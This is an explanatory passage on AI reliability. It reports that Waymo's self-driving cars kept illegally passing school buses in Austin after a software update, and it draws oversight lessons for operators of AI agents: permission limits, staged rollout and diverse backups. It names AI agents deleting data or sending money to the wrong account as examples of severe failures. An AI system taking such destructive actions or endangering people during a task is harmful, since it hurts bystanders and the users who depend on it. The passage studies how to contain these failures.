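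Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and believed that its cars now handled school buses better than people do. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is examining further incidents from January 2026, according to its page about the inquiry.

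The district's request shows a way to handle a severe failure that is too rare to affect an average. An operator whose system causes far fewer injuries overall can still keep it out of situations in which a known defect could kill a child. Operators of AI agents can similarly set a separate limit for each kind of severe failure, such as deleting data or sending money to the wrong account, and withhold the permissions that make it possible until tests show that the agent stays within the limit. An operator can reduce simultaneous failures by introducing a new version to a small part of the fleet first, or by keeping a different system or enough trained staff in reserve. A second copy of the same model would be a poor backup because it would probably fail on the same tasks.
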